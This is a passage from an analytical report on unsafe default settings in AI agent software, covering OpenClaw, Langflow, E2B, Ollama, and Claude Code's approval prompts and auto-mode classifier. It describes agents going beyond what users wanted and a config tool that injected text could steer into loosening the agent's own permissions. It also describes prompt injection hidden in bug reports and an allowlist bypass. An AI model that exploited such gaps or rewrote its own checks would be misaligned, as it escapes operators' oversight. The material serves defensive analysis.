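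Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the two harnesses' architecture, including the checker that fails open. That explanation is doubtful because the harnesses differ in many other ways, and the comparison didn't test Gemini CLI with and without a working checker. Many of the harmful actions also involve misusing a permitted tool. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong file to the wrong person, and a list of approved shell commands won't stop it.

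The trials may well have used a looser configuration than the one that Li and colleagues found in OpenClaw's source code. That configuration has an allowlist of six safe commands and a check for inline code, meaning code typed straight into a command, as in `python -c`. But Li and colleagues also report that agents using Gemini's Pro model tried to open a protected database with inline Python, and that file permissions stopped them. This suggests that the Python code ran. They used that model only on OpenClaw in the main experiment, so OpenClaw's check should have blocked the code. The agents also did their ordinary work with commands such as `curl`, which transfers data over a network and would be a surprising choice for a list of six safe commands.

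The finding about Conseca comes from reading the code and doesn't depend on any of this. Li and colleagues don't blame model companies' own harnesses in general, because Claude Code and Codex took unsafe actions at rates comparable to OpenClaw's.

### OpenClaw before and after April 2026

Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw denies commands in a sandbox, allows only listed commands on the host, lets approvals expire after 30 minutes and has no mode that approves everything. OpenClaw's current documentation describes almost the opposite for the host, mostly because it covers a different version. Li and colleagues finished recording reference data for their mock services on 27 March 2026 and ran the evaluation within about two weeks of that data collection. Version 2026.4.2, whose number suggests a release on 2 April, made "YOLO mode" the default for commands on the host.

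Operators could easily have missed the announcement of the new default. It appears in the release notes' general list of changes, after a feature for Android phones. The section for breaking changes is higher up and lists two sets of plugin settings that had moved.

Later versions also changed what OpenClaw does when it needs an approval but can't reach anyone. An older copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, which a user preserved on Hugging Face, lists three options: block the command, allow it if it is on the allowlist, or allow it regardless. The default has moved between blocking the command and allowing it regardless.

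| Version or set-up | Commands on the host | If nobody can answer a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Only listed commands, according to Li and colleagues | Block |
| 2026.4.2 (April 2026) | Run without prompts | Changed to match the no-prompt default |
| 2026.5.7 (May 2026) | Run without prompts | Allow |
| 2026.6.9 (June 2026) | Run without prompts | Block, if the operator has set no fallback |
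| Kilo's hosted version (undated) | Denied until the operator writes an allowlist | — |

The May entry comes from the edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* shipped with that version, and the June entry comes from the later edition. An operator who wrote the May value into a settings file would probably keep it after upgrading.

Unless the operator specifies where commands should run, OpenClaw runs them in a sandbox if one is configured and on the gateway's own machine if not. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* describes a hosted service based on OpenClaw that initially denies all host commands. Kilo may have chosen this deliberately, or it may have kept wording from OpenClaw's older documentation, which its page closely resembles. Kilo also explains that OpenClaw applies the stricter of two policies, one in its main configuration and one in a file on the host. An installation with an explicit host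 policy from March could therefore have stayed strict through the April change.

The same April release made OpenClaw discard invalid values in the host file and use the documented defaults instead. This is a sensible way to handle typing errors if the default is strict, but the default after the release was to run everything. An operator who misspelled "allowlist" in that file, and had set nothing stricter elsewhere, would probably have had no restrictions.

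OpenClaw's no-prompt default can carry over into other products. When OpenClaw uses Claude Code, this default also starts Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. An operator who has read only Anthropic's documentation would wrongly expect either a permission prompt or a classifier.

*Safer Than YOLO* describes OpenClaw's alternative, also called auto mode. Commands on the allowlist run at once, and a reviewing model can give any other command one-time approval if the risk is low. If the model is unsure, times out or is unavailable, OpenClaw asks a person, and if it can't reach one, it uses the host's fallback. If that fallback is "allow", left over from an earlier setup, the command runs without approval from the model or a person. OpenClaw's maintainers call auto mode the best fit for businesses and may eventually make it the default for more users,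 but they write, "We are not changing the default today."

### One trusted operator

OpenClaw runs host commands without prompts by default because its maintainers designed it as a personal assistant, with one trusted operator for each gateway. That person can already run any command on the machine, so a prompt doesn't protect the machine from them and only lets them check that the agent has understood what they want. In the security documentation, the maintainers therefore call the default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". They have since widened the model from one person to a team whose members trust each other.

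This argument is reasonable as long as only the operator can influence the agent, and some of OpenClaw's other defaults help ensure that. The gateway listens on loopback in an ordinary installation. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent, so a stranger who finds the agent's phone number can't simply tell it to run a command. Group chats need to be on an allowlist.

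Suppose a ten-person company connects its agent to Slack, lets everyone in the workspace message it, and later adds a contractor. The contractor asks the agent to find the customer database's password and post it in the chat. The agent may refuse, but that depends on the model's judgement. No approval prompt appears, because the contractor is an allowed sender and commands on the host machine don't need approval.

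According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read every session on the gateway, including other people's conversations, so a contractor at a startup could ask the agent what the founders had been discussing. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

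Default settings can also give strangers access that the operator never decided to grant. Some workplace chat channels trust every member of the workspace by default. OpenClaw's container images, ready-made packages for running it on a server, listen beyond the loopback address, which accepts only local connections, and rely on the operator to set up authentication. These defaults don't show how many operators leave their gateways exposed.

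An agent that only its owner can message still reads emails and web pages written by strangers, which may contain instructions. OpenClaw usually closes reports of attacks that use such instructions without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. That is a fair rule for sorting bug reports, but it doesn't reduce the danger to the operator. If there is no sandbox or approval policy, an attack that manipulates the model can run commands without getting past anything else. OpenClaw itself advises assuming that the model can be manipulated and limiting the damage, which is hard to reconcile with giving the model an unrestricted shell.

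The maintainers' argument is weakest when an operator gives more people access to the agent. Their reasoning depends on who can reach it, but the command setting stays permissive until somebody tightens it. OpenClaw has an audit command that looks for open access combined with powerful tools. Its automatic repair option replaces common open group settings with allowlists and tightens file permissions, but the listed repairs don't include restoring command prompts.

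OpenClaw also publishes a hardened configuration that keeps the gateway on loopback and blocks host commands. Operators have to find and copy it themselves, and its login token is the placeholder "replace-with-long-random-token".

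## How does an example setting get into production?

An operator who pastes OpenClaw's hardened configuration into a live system without replacing the sample token will probably get an error. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway now won't start with a blank token or a published example placeholder. That check only catches values the developers know about. Sample values and defaults reach production (systems that do real work) by at least seven routes, and one value can take several in turn.

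### Silence

If a setting is missing, the program uses the fallback in its code, as AutoGPT did when users pressed Enter. In Langflow, a visual editor for building agents, the fallback was automatic login. Unless the operator turned off `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN`, everyone who opened the editor became a superuser, with full control of the server, without entering a password.

This was convenient for one person trying out Langflow on a laptop, but on a server that other machines could reach, it gave control to anyone who connected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0 as affected. IBM, which publishes Langflow, says the login tokens lasted 365 days.

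In version 1.13, Langflow's official packages and container images began requiring a password by default, and the server won't start without one. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* explains that the developers make this change in a commit that exists only in official releases. An operator who installs from the development code and leaves the login setting blank probably still gets automatic login.

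### Copying a quick start

Langflow's documentation gives new users a settings file to copy, with the password `REPLACE_WITH_A_STRONG_PASSWORD`. The server won't start with Langflow's old default password, "langflow", but the documentation doesn't mention a similar check for this placeholder. An operator who pastes the file unedited may pass the server's password check with a password that anyone can look up.

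E2B, a company that provides isolated cloud machines for agents, has a riskier example in its quick start for OpenClaw. The script begins by choosing the gateway's token:

```javascript
const TOKEN = process.env.OPENCLAW_APP_TOKEN || 'my-gateway-token'
```

If the variable is missing, perhaps because its name is misspelled, the operator gets a publicly known string, as with "default-token" in Google's Gemini CLI example. The script then turns off device authentication, which would otherwise make each new browser wait for approval. It also makes the gateway listen on all interfaces so that E2B's proxy can reach it.

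These choices make sense for a demonstration, because the reader can click the link the script prints and the agent works. E2B labels the device settings as insecure in a code comment, and its script requests a machine for only an hour. But if someone turns the script into a permanent service, the token may be the only barrier left, and a stranger who finds the gateway's address could look up the token in the guide.

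Further down the page, E2B provides a second script to "restore secure device authentication after initial testing". By then the reader has a working agent, and they will see no error message if they skip this step. The second script restores the approval step, but it contains the same fallback token, so the token problem remains.

The flag that disabled device authentication no longer has any effect in current versions of OpenClaw, so a new browser goes through the normal pairing process even if the script sets the flag. It would still work on an older version. OpenClaw's documentation doesn't list the placeholders that the gateway rejects, so an operator would have to check the public source code to see whether "my-gateway-token" is one of them.

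### Templates and forks

Developers also copy defaults from each other. RustyClaw, an agent written in Rust, has a default persona in its core package. A comment in *soul.rs* describes the persona as "Modeled after the openclaw SOUL.md template". If the program can't find a SOUL.md file, it writes this default text to disk and loads it. The folder then contains a persona file that looks as if the operator created it.

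The copy includes the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally", which OpenClaw has since replaced in its own template. RustyClaw's developers may have kept the line on purpose. But in general, later improvements to a template don't reach copies that people have already made.

RustyClaw does have a way to recognise untouched text. A function called `needs_hatching` returns "true" if the persona file is missing or exactly matches the current default. This is the kind of check that Scout would need for its garden-furniture goal, but it has two weaknesses:

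- A single changed character makes the file count as customised. The template invites the agent to edit the file, so the agent could make that change before any person had read it.
- If RustyClaw's developers revise the default, an untouched file from an older version no longer matches it and also counts as customised. Comparing the file with every default the project has ever shipped would fix this.

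Loading the file doesn't depend on the check either, so the agent can run on the default persona whatever the function returns.

Popular software projects rarely seem to copy whole instruction files from one another. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active repositories and found 5,998 sets of instructions in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Only 1.0% were near-duplicates of another owner's file, and 3.4% shared a paragraph word for word with files from at least two other owners.

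Generated text was more common, with 15.8% carrying signs of a command such as Claude Code's `/init`, which makes the agent draft its own instruction file. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Init Fossilization" for drafts that nobody reviews or updates. In Zarzycki's data, 82.4% of the sets with a generator's signature had later edits. But an edit to one line doesn't mean anyone checked the rest, and projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars probably get more attention than a company's internal scripts.

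Settings can also move between products. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex includes an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings. An operator who switches to Codex could bring along settings chosen for a harness with different rules.

### Packaging

Packaging can change a program's network settings. A container bundles a program with the files it needs and usually gives it a private network with its own loopback interface. A server that listens only on loopback therefore can't accept connections from outside the container. Packagers often solve this by making the server listen on all interfaces.

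If the operator leaves the network setting blank, OpenClaw automatically chooses the address its gateway listens on. It uses loopback on an ordinary machine but, according to its documentation, 0.0.0.0 when it detects a container. Authentication limits the risk, because the gateway refuses connections if the operator hasn't configured a valid way to log in.

A firewall may give less protection than the operator expects. When an operator publishes a container's port, Docker sends the traffic through its own forwarding rules. OpenClaw warns that the host's ordinary rules for incoming traffic aren't enough to control it. An operator could block the port with a common firewall tool, see the rule listed, and still have a gateway the internet can reach.

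Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine unless the operator changes the variable `OLLAMA_HOST`. But the example in Ollama's *FAQ* of how to set environment variables on Mac and Linux sets this variable to 0.0.0.0. Someone who only wants to change how long a model stays in memory could paste the whole example and open the server to the network.

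Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, call this Ollama's documented multi-user configuration and say that it makes network-wide exposure the recommended way to deploy the program. That overstates what is in the FAQ, where 0.0.0.0 is an example and not a recommendation. But other people have repeated the example:

- Drupal's *How to set up a provider* tells readers to open Ollama's port in the firewall and serve it at 0.0.0.0, and cites the FAQ. The guide then tests the server from the same machine, which would have worked with the default.
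- NixOS, a Linux distribution, keeps loopback as the default in its Ollama package but gives 0.0.0.0 as the example value.
- openSUSE, another distribution, sets loopback explicitly and adds the comment "set it to 0.0.0.0 for global network access".

openSUSE's version is the best of these because a reader learns what the value does before copying it.

### A changed environment

A setting can also become unsafe without changing. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that developers of AI server software often assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. That assumption may be true when the operator installs the program but no longer true after they move it to a different network.

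For example, OpenClaw's early gateway could automatically approve connections from its own machine to keep setup smooth, according to *Network hub*, an older OpenClaw page that survives in a copy on Hugging Face. This is reasonable on a laptop, since a program that connects over loopback is already running there.

The operator might later move the agent to a server and put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from the internet and passes them to the agent. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the agent, as it often does, every request reaches the agent from a local address, so a stranger's request looks as if it came from the machine itself.

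*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that until late January 2026, the gateway in OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, had authentication off by default and trusted any connection through a reverse proxy as local. Bitdefender blames the same combination for exposed control panels, but notes that many installations were properly secured.

*From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* (Zavodchik and Ganor, 2026) instead describes the problem as listening on all interfaces without authentication, which confuses two faults. A gateway that listens on all interfaces lets strangers connect directly, but their connections come from their own addresses and don't look local. Restricting the gateway to loopback blocks those direct connections, but it doesn't block connections through a proxy on the same machine, because the proxy connects over loopback.

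The same assumption also appeared in OpenClaw's optional plugin for BlueBubbles, which connects the agent to Apple's iMessage. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), the plugin treated every request from a loopback address as authenticated. GitLab's *OpenClaw BlueBubbles webhook auth bypass via loopback proxy trust* adds that it did so even when the password was wrong or missing. An operator who had set a strong password could have lost its protection by adding a proxy. OpenClaw fixed the plugin in version 2026.2.12.

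The current gateway is stricter about proxies. If it uses a token or password, it rejects requests forwarded by a proxy on the same machine until the operator lists that proxy as trusted. The operator has to fix an error during setup, but that is much better than a gateway that runs without errors and accepts requests from anyone.

### Updates

OpenClaw's switch to running commands without prompts in April 2026 changed what a blank setting meant. Updates can also make a blank setting safer. NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.2.24* records a change to the agent's "heartbeat", a periodic check that can produce messages. If the operator hadn't chosen where to send them, the target changed from "last" to "none". This prevented unwanted messages in people's chats, but anyone who relied on the old default would have stopped receiving heartbeat messages. MCP servers without a fixed version carry the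 same risk that an update will change their behaviour.

An update can also make an agent start using files it previously ignored. Claude Code began supporting AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026, according to Zarzycki, who a month later found 2,566 projects with this file but no CLAUDE.md. In projects that already had the file, Claude Code could start following instructions written for other agents without anyone editing them.

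Langflow's move to password login shows how old choices can survive a better default:

- An explicit `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=true` in an old settings file overrides the new default.
- Turning automatic login off doesn't cancel sessions or keys that Langflow has already issued. Because the login tokens lasted 365 days, some could keep working for months after an upgrade.
- In version 1.10.1 and earlier, turning off automatic login should have removed a built-in superuser account with a publicly known password. *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* reports that the account could survive if someone had already used it.

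In the last case, the operator had found the unsafe default and changed it, but the server still accepted the default password.

The upgrade can also lock out owners whose accounts have a generated password they never saw, because automatic login made it unnecessary. To recover their work, these owners are told by Langflow to turn automatic login back on, set a new password and turn automatic login off again, limiting access to trusted local users in the meantime. An owner who forgets to turn it off again has recreated the original problem, and a later change to the default won't fix it because the unsafe value is now set explicitly.

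Stricter updates can also lead to permanent exceptions. According to NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, OpenClaw now blocks a plugin if the safety scan finds dangerous code or can't finish. Some installations that used to work may now need an explicit override. If an operator puts that override in a setup script to get one plugin working, it could also apply to the next plugin.

### Agents that write their own configuration

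OpenClaw has a tool that lets the agent change the gateway's configuration, so an owner can switch models by asking in a chat instead of editing a file. The tool blocked changes to settings on a protected list. GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the developers maintained this list by hand, and it did not keep up as the configuration gained new settings.

Suppose a developer adds a setting that controls where the gateway forwards credentials. They also have to add it to the forbidden list. If they forget, everything still works without errors, but the agent can change the setting.

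According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the unprotected settings included some that affected command execution, network behaviour and the operator's policy controls. Hostile text could have led the model to change them, and the changes could have survived a restart. GitLab rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. The advisory doesn't report any attacks that used it.

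In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw replaced the forbidden list with a list of permitted settings and made the tool reject everything else. If a developer adds a setting but forgets to list it, the agent can't change it, and an owner who needs that change will probably complain. Saltzer and Schroeder described this asymmetry in 1975. The permitted list still includes some prompt settings, so the fix protects permissions better than it protects the agent's instructions.

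Coding agents have another way to change their own settings, because they can often edit files in the project folder and the harness may read its settings from there. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's settings file can't switch on auto mode or bypassPermissions. For programs that offer a settings interface, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) suggests trying to change a setting once with the person's credentials and once with the agent's. Only the first attempt should succeed.

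### An invented example of how a default spreads

A rough formula gives the number of installations that an unsafe default leaves open to the internet:

exposed installations = installations × share keeping the default × share reachable from the internet

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has 100,000 installations, 60% keep an unsafe default and 5% are reachable from the internet. Then 100,000 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 3,000 installations are exposed.

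The developers could warn users or change the default. Suppose a third of the 60,000 operators with the unsafe value act on a warning. To estimate the effect of a new default, the developers need to know how those operators got the old one. Say 45,000 left the setting blank and 15,000 copied a sample file that sets the value explicitly. The new default applies only to the first group, and 5,000 of them turn the old behaviour back on because something stopped working.

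| Action | Installations with the unsafe value | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Warning | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| New default | 20,000 | 1,000 |

With these numbers, two-thirds of the operators would have to act on a warning for it to work as well as the new default. The new default also protects future users who leave the setting blank, whereas each of them would have to act on a warning.

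The result depends heavily on how many operators copied the old value from the sample file. If more than 37,500 of the 60,000 had copied it, the warning would fix more installations than the new default. If all of them had, the new default would fix none. The developers should therefore correct the sample file when they change the default, and warn the people who already have a copy.

If the warning appears inside the program, both methods also depend on people installing updates. If only 40% of each group updated, the new default would leave 2,200 installations exposed and the warning would leave 2,600.

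The formula also assumes that operators whose installations are reachable from the internet keep the default as often as everyone else, but they may be more careful. In early 2026, Pluto Security's *Moltbot(Clawdbot) in the Wild* found hundreds of OpenClaw gateways and control panels on the public internet, and most appeared to have authentication. If only 20% of the 5,000 reachable installations in the example kept the unsafe default, 1,000 would be exposed instead of 3,000, even if the developers changed nothing.

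## Why do people leave defaults in place, and do approval prompts help?

The figure of 60% of operators keeping the unsafe default in that example was invented. Real counts for ordinary server software show that people leave most settings alone. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, obtained the settings of every customer running one version of a commercial storage system, many thousands in all. Of the system's 412 documented settings, only 25 had been changed from the default by more than half of the customers, and 96 had not been changed by anyone.

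Xu and colleagues compared this with the web server Apache and the database MySQL, using configuration files posted online. Many of the files came from people asking for help with a problem, so the storage data are more reliable. The researchers also sampled user-reported problems, including some with Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets on many machines. The last column of the table shows how many of the errors in that sample came from wrongly keeping a default.

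| Software | Settings studied | Changed by more than half of users | Changed by under 1% of users | Errors from a wrongly kept default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage system | 412 | 6.1% | 54.1% | 45.4% (94 of 207) |
| Apache | 90 | 16.7% | 31.1% | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| MySQL | 221 | 10.0% | 49.8% | 53.3% (24 of 45) |
| Hadoop | — | — | — | 30.0% (12 of 40) |

In one of the Hadoop cases, the operator left the data folders at their default location inside `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files. Everything worked until the machines restarted and the data were lost. Xu and colleagues suggest that users tend to keep whatever settings work on the first run and don't go back to check the rest.

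The middle columns count customers who studied a setting and agreed with the default together with those who never knew the setting existed. The last column doesn't show how likely a kept default is to be wrong, because people with a good default have nothing to report. Most of the errors didn't involve obscure settings. At the storage company, only 3.2% of the wrongly kept defaults were for settings that fewer than 5% of customers ever changed.

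Developers add to the problem by creating settings when they can't decide on a value. Xu and colleagues quote a discussion in which Hadoop's developers weren't sure what value to choose, and somebody asked, "how about making it configurable?" The researchers searched the mailing lists and the web and surveyed 15 Hadoop users, but found nobody who had used the setting. Across the four products, developers added settings almost seven times as fast as they removed them.

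### Wrong settings that cause no error

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real configuration errors, 309 from a commercial storage system and the rest from four open-source systems. Depending on the system, 70.0% to 85.5% of the errors were mistakes in setting a value. Of those, 38.1% to 53.7% broke a rule about the format or the permitted values, so an automatic checker could have caught them. The others, roughly half, were valid settings that were wrong for that operator.

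Between 12.2% and 29.7% of the mistakes in setting values also came from conflicting values. And 21.7% to 57.3% of all the errors involved configuration outside the system itself, sometimes on a different machine. OpenClaw had this kind of problem when a reverse proxy made strangers' requests to it look local.

Even when a setting breaks a rule, the program may not report it. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study with the same lead author, tested seven server programs. The researchers' tool read each program's source code to work out the rules for its settings, for example that a number must be between 4 and 255. It then broke one rule at a time, started the program and ran the program's own tests. The researchers counted a reaction as bad if the program didn't point to the faulty setting.

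They found 743 bad reactions. In 599 of them (81%), the program passed its tests but silently replaced or ignored the operator's value. The web proxy Squid, for instance, treated on/off settings as "off" unless the operator had typed exactly "on", so an operator who typed "yes" or "enable" turned the setting off without any warning.

The researchers planted these errors, so the 81% doesn't show how often real operators run into silent failures. Squid alone accounts for 187 of the 599, and one piece of faulty code can affect many settings. The researchers also reviewed real cases from four of the systems and estimated that better checks and error messages could have prevented 24% to 38% of them.

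### What carries over to agents

People who keep whatever works on the first run probably do the same with agents, and an agent with a public token and no spending limit will work fine at first. Xu and colleagues also found in 2015 that people mostly change settings with a visible effect, such as turning on a feature, and a fallback token has no visible effect until a stranger uses it.

Other parts of this research carry over less well:

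- A bad storage setting eventually slows the system down or loses data, and somebody calls support. As Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a permission that is too broad can go unnoticed, so support records would miss most unsafe defaults in agents.
- Automatic checkers work on settings with a fixed format. Goals are ordinary sentences, so a leftover "Solve world hunger" would pass.
- The storage system's customers were mostly businesses with professional administrators, whereas many people install agents on their own laptops.

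The biggest difference is that some agent defaults interrupt people. Unlike the location of a data folder, a default that requires approval can stop a developer dozens of times a day, so people have a reason to change it, and many do. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, while Claude Code still asked for approval by default, 62% of users had used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

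Anthropic also found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt. It reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything, but its wording leaves unclear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run any code if the percentages are of all active users, and about half did if they are of rule writers.

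People tend to leave a permissive default in place because they don't notice it. They also tend to loosen a strict default when it keeps interrupting them. Both habits leave the agent with broad permissions, so a developer who sets an agent to ask before every action can't assume that the setting will still be on a month later.

### What a high approval rate can show

Approval prompts are still one of the main protections for agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 relied on people approving actions while the agent ran. They also describe how this fails when users turn into "OK-button machines".

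Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's August announcement gives 97%, without explaining the difference. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats the 93% as an admission that human review isn't working as designed. That may be true, but the approval rate doesn't show it, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of it.

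A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless. If an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and 10 of the requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and approves 99%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97%, but on average catches fewer than one of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may be reading the plans but approving commands without reading them. A plan is also much easier to disagree with. A developer might reject one because they'd rather use a different library, but they would rarely have a similar reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

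### A test with planted commands

Measuring people's attention to approval prompts requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

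The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including nearly all of the ones that testers refused and 800 that testers approved:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the classifier and the testers had both checked the commands, the classifier would have refused 937 and the testers only 6 more. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

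This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rates, though 13.6% may be too low for people working on their own projects. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The decline over a session could also be partly because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the later responses. Anthropic also published the result to justify removing most of the prompts. Still, the true rate would have to be much higher for routine prompts to look like strong protection.

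Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, since users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If auto mode led to many more flags for mild incidents, its percentage would fall even if serious harm were just as common.

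The classifier also makes mistakes. Before the August study, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

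Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable, partly because none of the 21 systems relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions. Auto mode's classifier does roughly that, and auto mode has been the default for many Claude Code users since August. This weakens their argument from industry practice, but their point that only users know what they meant still holds.

### Why experienced users approve automatically

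In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, that share is over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions, and the rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

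Anthropic attributes the rise to users gradually building trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to suit them. Trust could be reasonable after hundreds of sessions without a serious problem. But someone tired of prompts would make the same change, and people who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session.

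The interruptions are some evidence that experienced users still pay attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they step in more often when something seems unusual. But part of the increase may just be interruptions replacing refusals, since a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt it. Interruptions also only help if the user notices the problem before the agent finishes the action.

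### Fewer prompts with a sandbox

A sandbox can also reduce prompts, because the agent doesn't need to ask about actions inside the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

Suppose an agent used to ask for approval 100 times, and one request was dangerous. A sandbox that removed 84 harmless requests would leave 16, including the dangerous one. A user might read 16 requests properly. Anthropic says that people pay less attention to each approval as the number grows, and the planted-command test also suggests this. But a user who has already learned to click "approve" might keep doing it.

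The 84% figure also doesn't measure whether the sandbox had sensible limits. A sandbox that lets the agent into the folder where a developer keeps their passwords would remove many prompts, including some the developer needed to see. Anthropic's engineers are better able than most people to configure a sandbox. The company describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

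### Allowlists that are hard to understand

Operators can also reduce prompts by listing the actions an agent may take without asking. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, IBM researchers Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) examined this feature in OpenClaw's February 2026 code. Permissions could apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, with complex rules about which took priority. The researchers conclude that users will find these policies hard to understand and may weaken their own protection by mistake.

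An audit can miss this type of mistake because every line is valid. An operator might want to let an agent run one command during one session, but write a rule that allows it everywhere. The audit has no information about what the operator wanted. Yin and colleagues found the same problem, values that were valid but wrong, in about half of their cases. Eykholt and colleagues base their conclusion on OpenClaw's design, though, and didn't measure how many operators make this mistake.

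Professional developers get allowlists wrong too. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested a company's assistant for fixing bugs on GitHub. The developers had allowed the `find` command but blocked its `-exec` option, which runs other programs. They had overlooked `-ok`, which does the same after asking for confirmation, and an attacker could supply the confirmation automatically.

The assistant started work when a project's owner put a special tag on a bug report. Its developers told the researchers that an owner who did this was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the researchers could hide instructions in a bug report by putting them inside a link with no visible text. The assistant read the instructions where the owner saw only a blank space, so even an owner who read every word on the page would have approved the attack.

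### Who is responsible for an unsafe default?

Some developers blame operators for bad settings because the documentation told operators what to do. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported the problems they had found in 2013, one developer answered that the manual covered the point "near the top". Another wrote that the problem didn't matter "if you work exactly and carefully", and that anyone who doesn't work that way shouldn't be running a server.

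A better version of this argument is that operators know things designers can't, such as whether a machine holds customer records and who can connect to it, and that operators are also the ones who benefit from a looser setting. Claude Code's option for turning off all permission prompts is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anyone who types that has read the warning, so it would be odd to blame Anthropic for not making the risk clear.

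The argument for holding designers responsible is that they could have predicted that operators would leave defaults in place. Xu and colleagues point out that MySQL's manual had 4,502 pages, and that operators don't write the code and often can't read it. They compare human mistakes to hardware failures, which engineers expect and plan for. The 2015 figures make operators' behavior fairly easy to predict. If most customers will leave 94% of the settings alone, whoever picks the defaults is in practice choosing for most of them. The designer can also fix a bad default once, while thousands of operators would each have to find it.

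A warning doesn't help if the operator can't act on it. Eykholt and colleagues also tested a platform for building agents. Its developers had added few restrictions because they thought of it as a place to experiment, and they expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. But the platform ran users' code in containers with unrestricted outgoing connections, and files from one session could remain in another. Users couldn't have fixed these problems because they came from the platform's own settings.

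Designers are therefore most responsible for settings that nobody sees or that operators can't change, and operators are most responsible when they deliberately override a clear warning. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user clicks "Don't ask again". The user chose it, but possibly after fifty prompts, when the testers in Anthropic's study were catching about one dangerous command in twenty. Wang and colleagues note that these clicks keep widening an agent's permissions and that products have no good way to narrow them again. A designer who knows this can't treat every click as an informed decision.

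Replacing the prompts with a classifier moves more, but not all, of the responsibility to the designer. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In auto mode, users have to recognise those changes without a prompt for each one.

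## How common are unsafe defaults in deployed agents?

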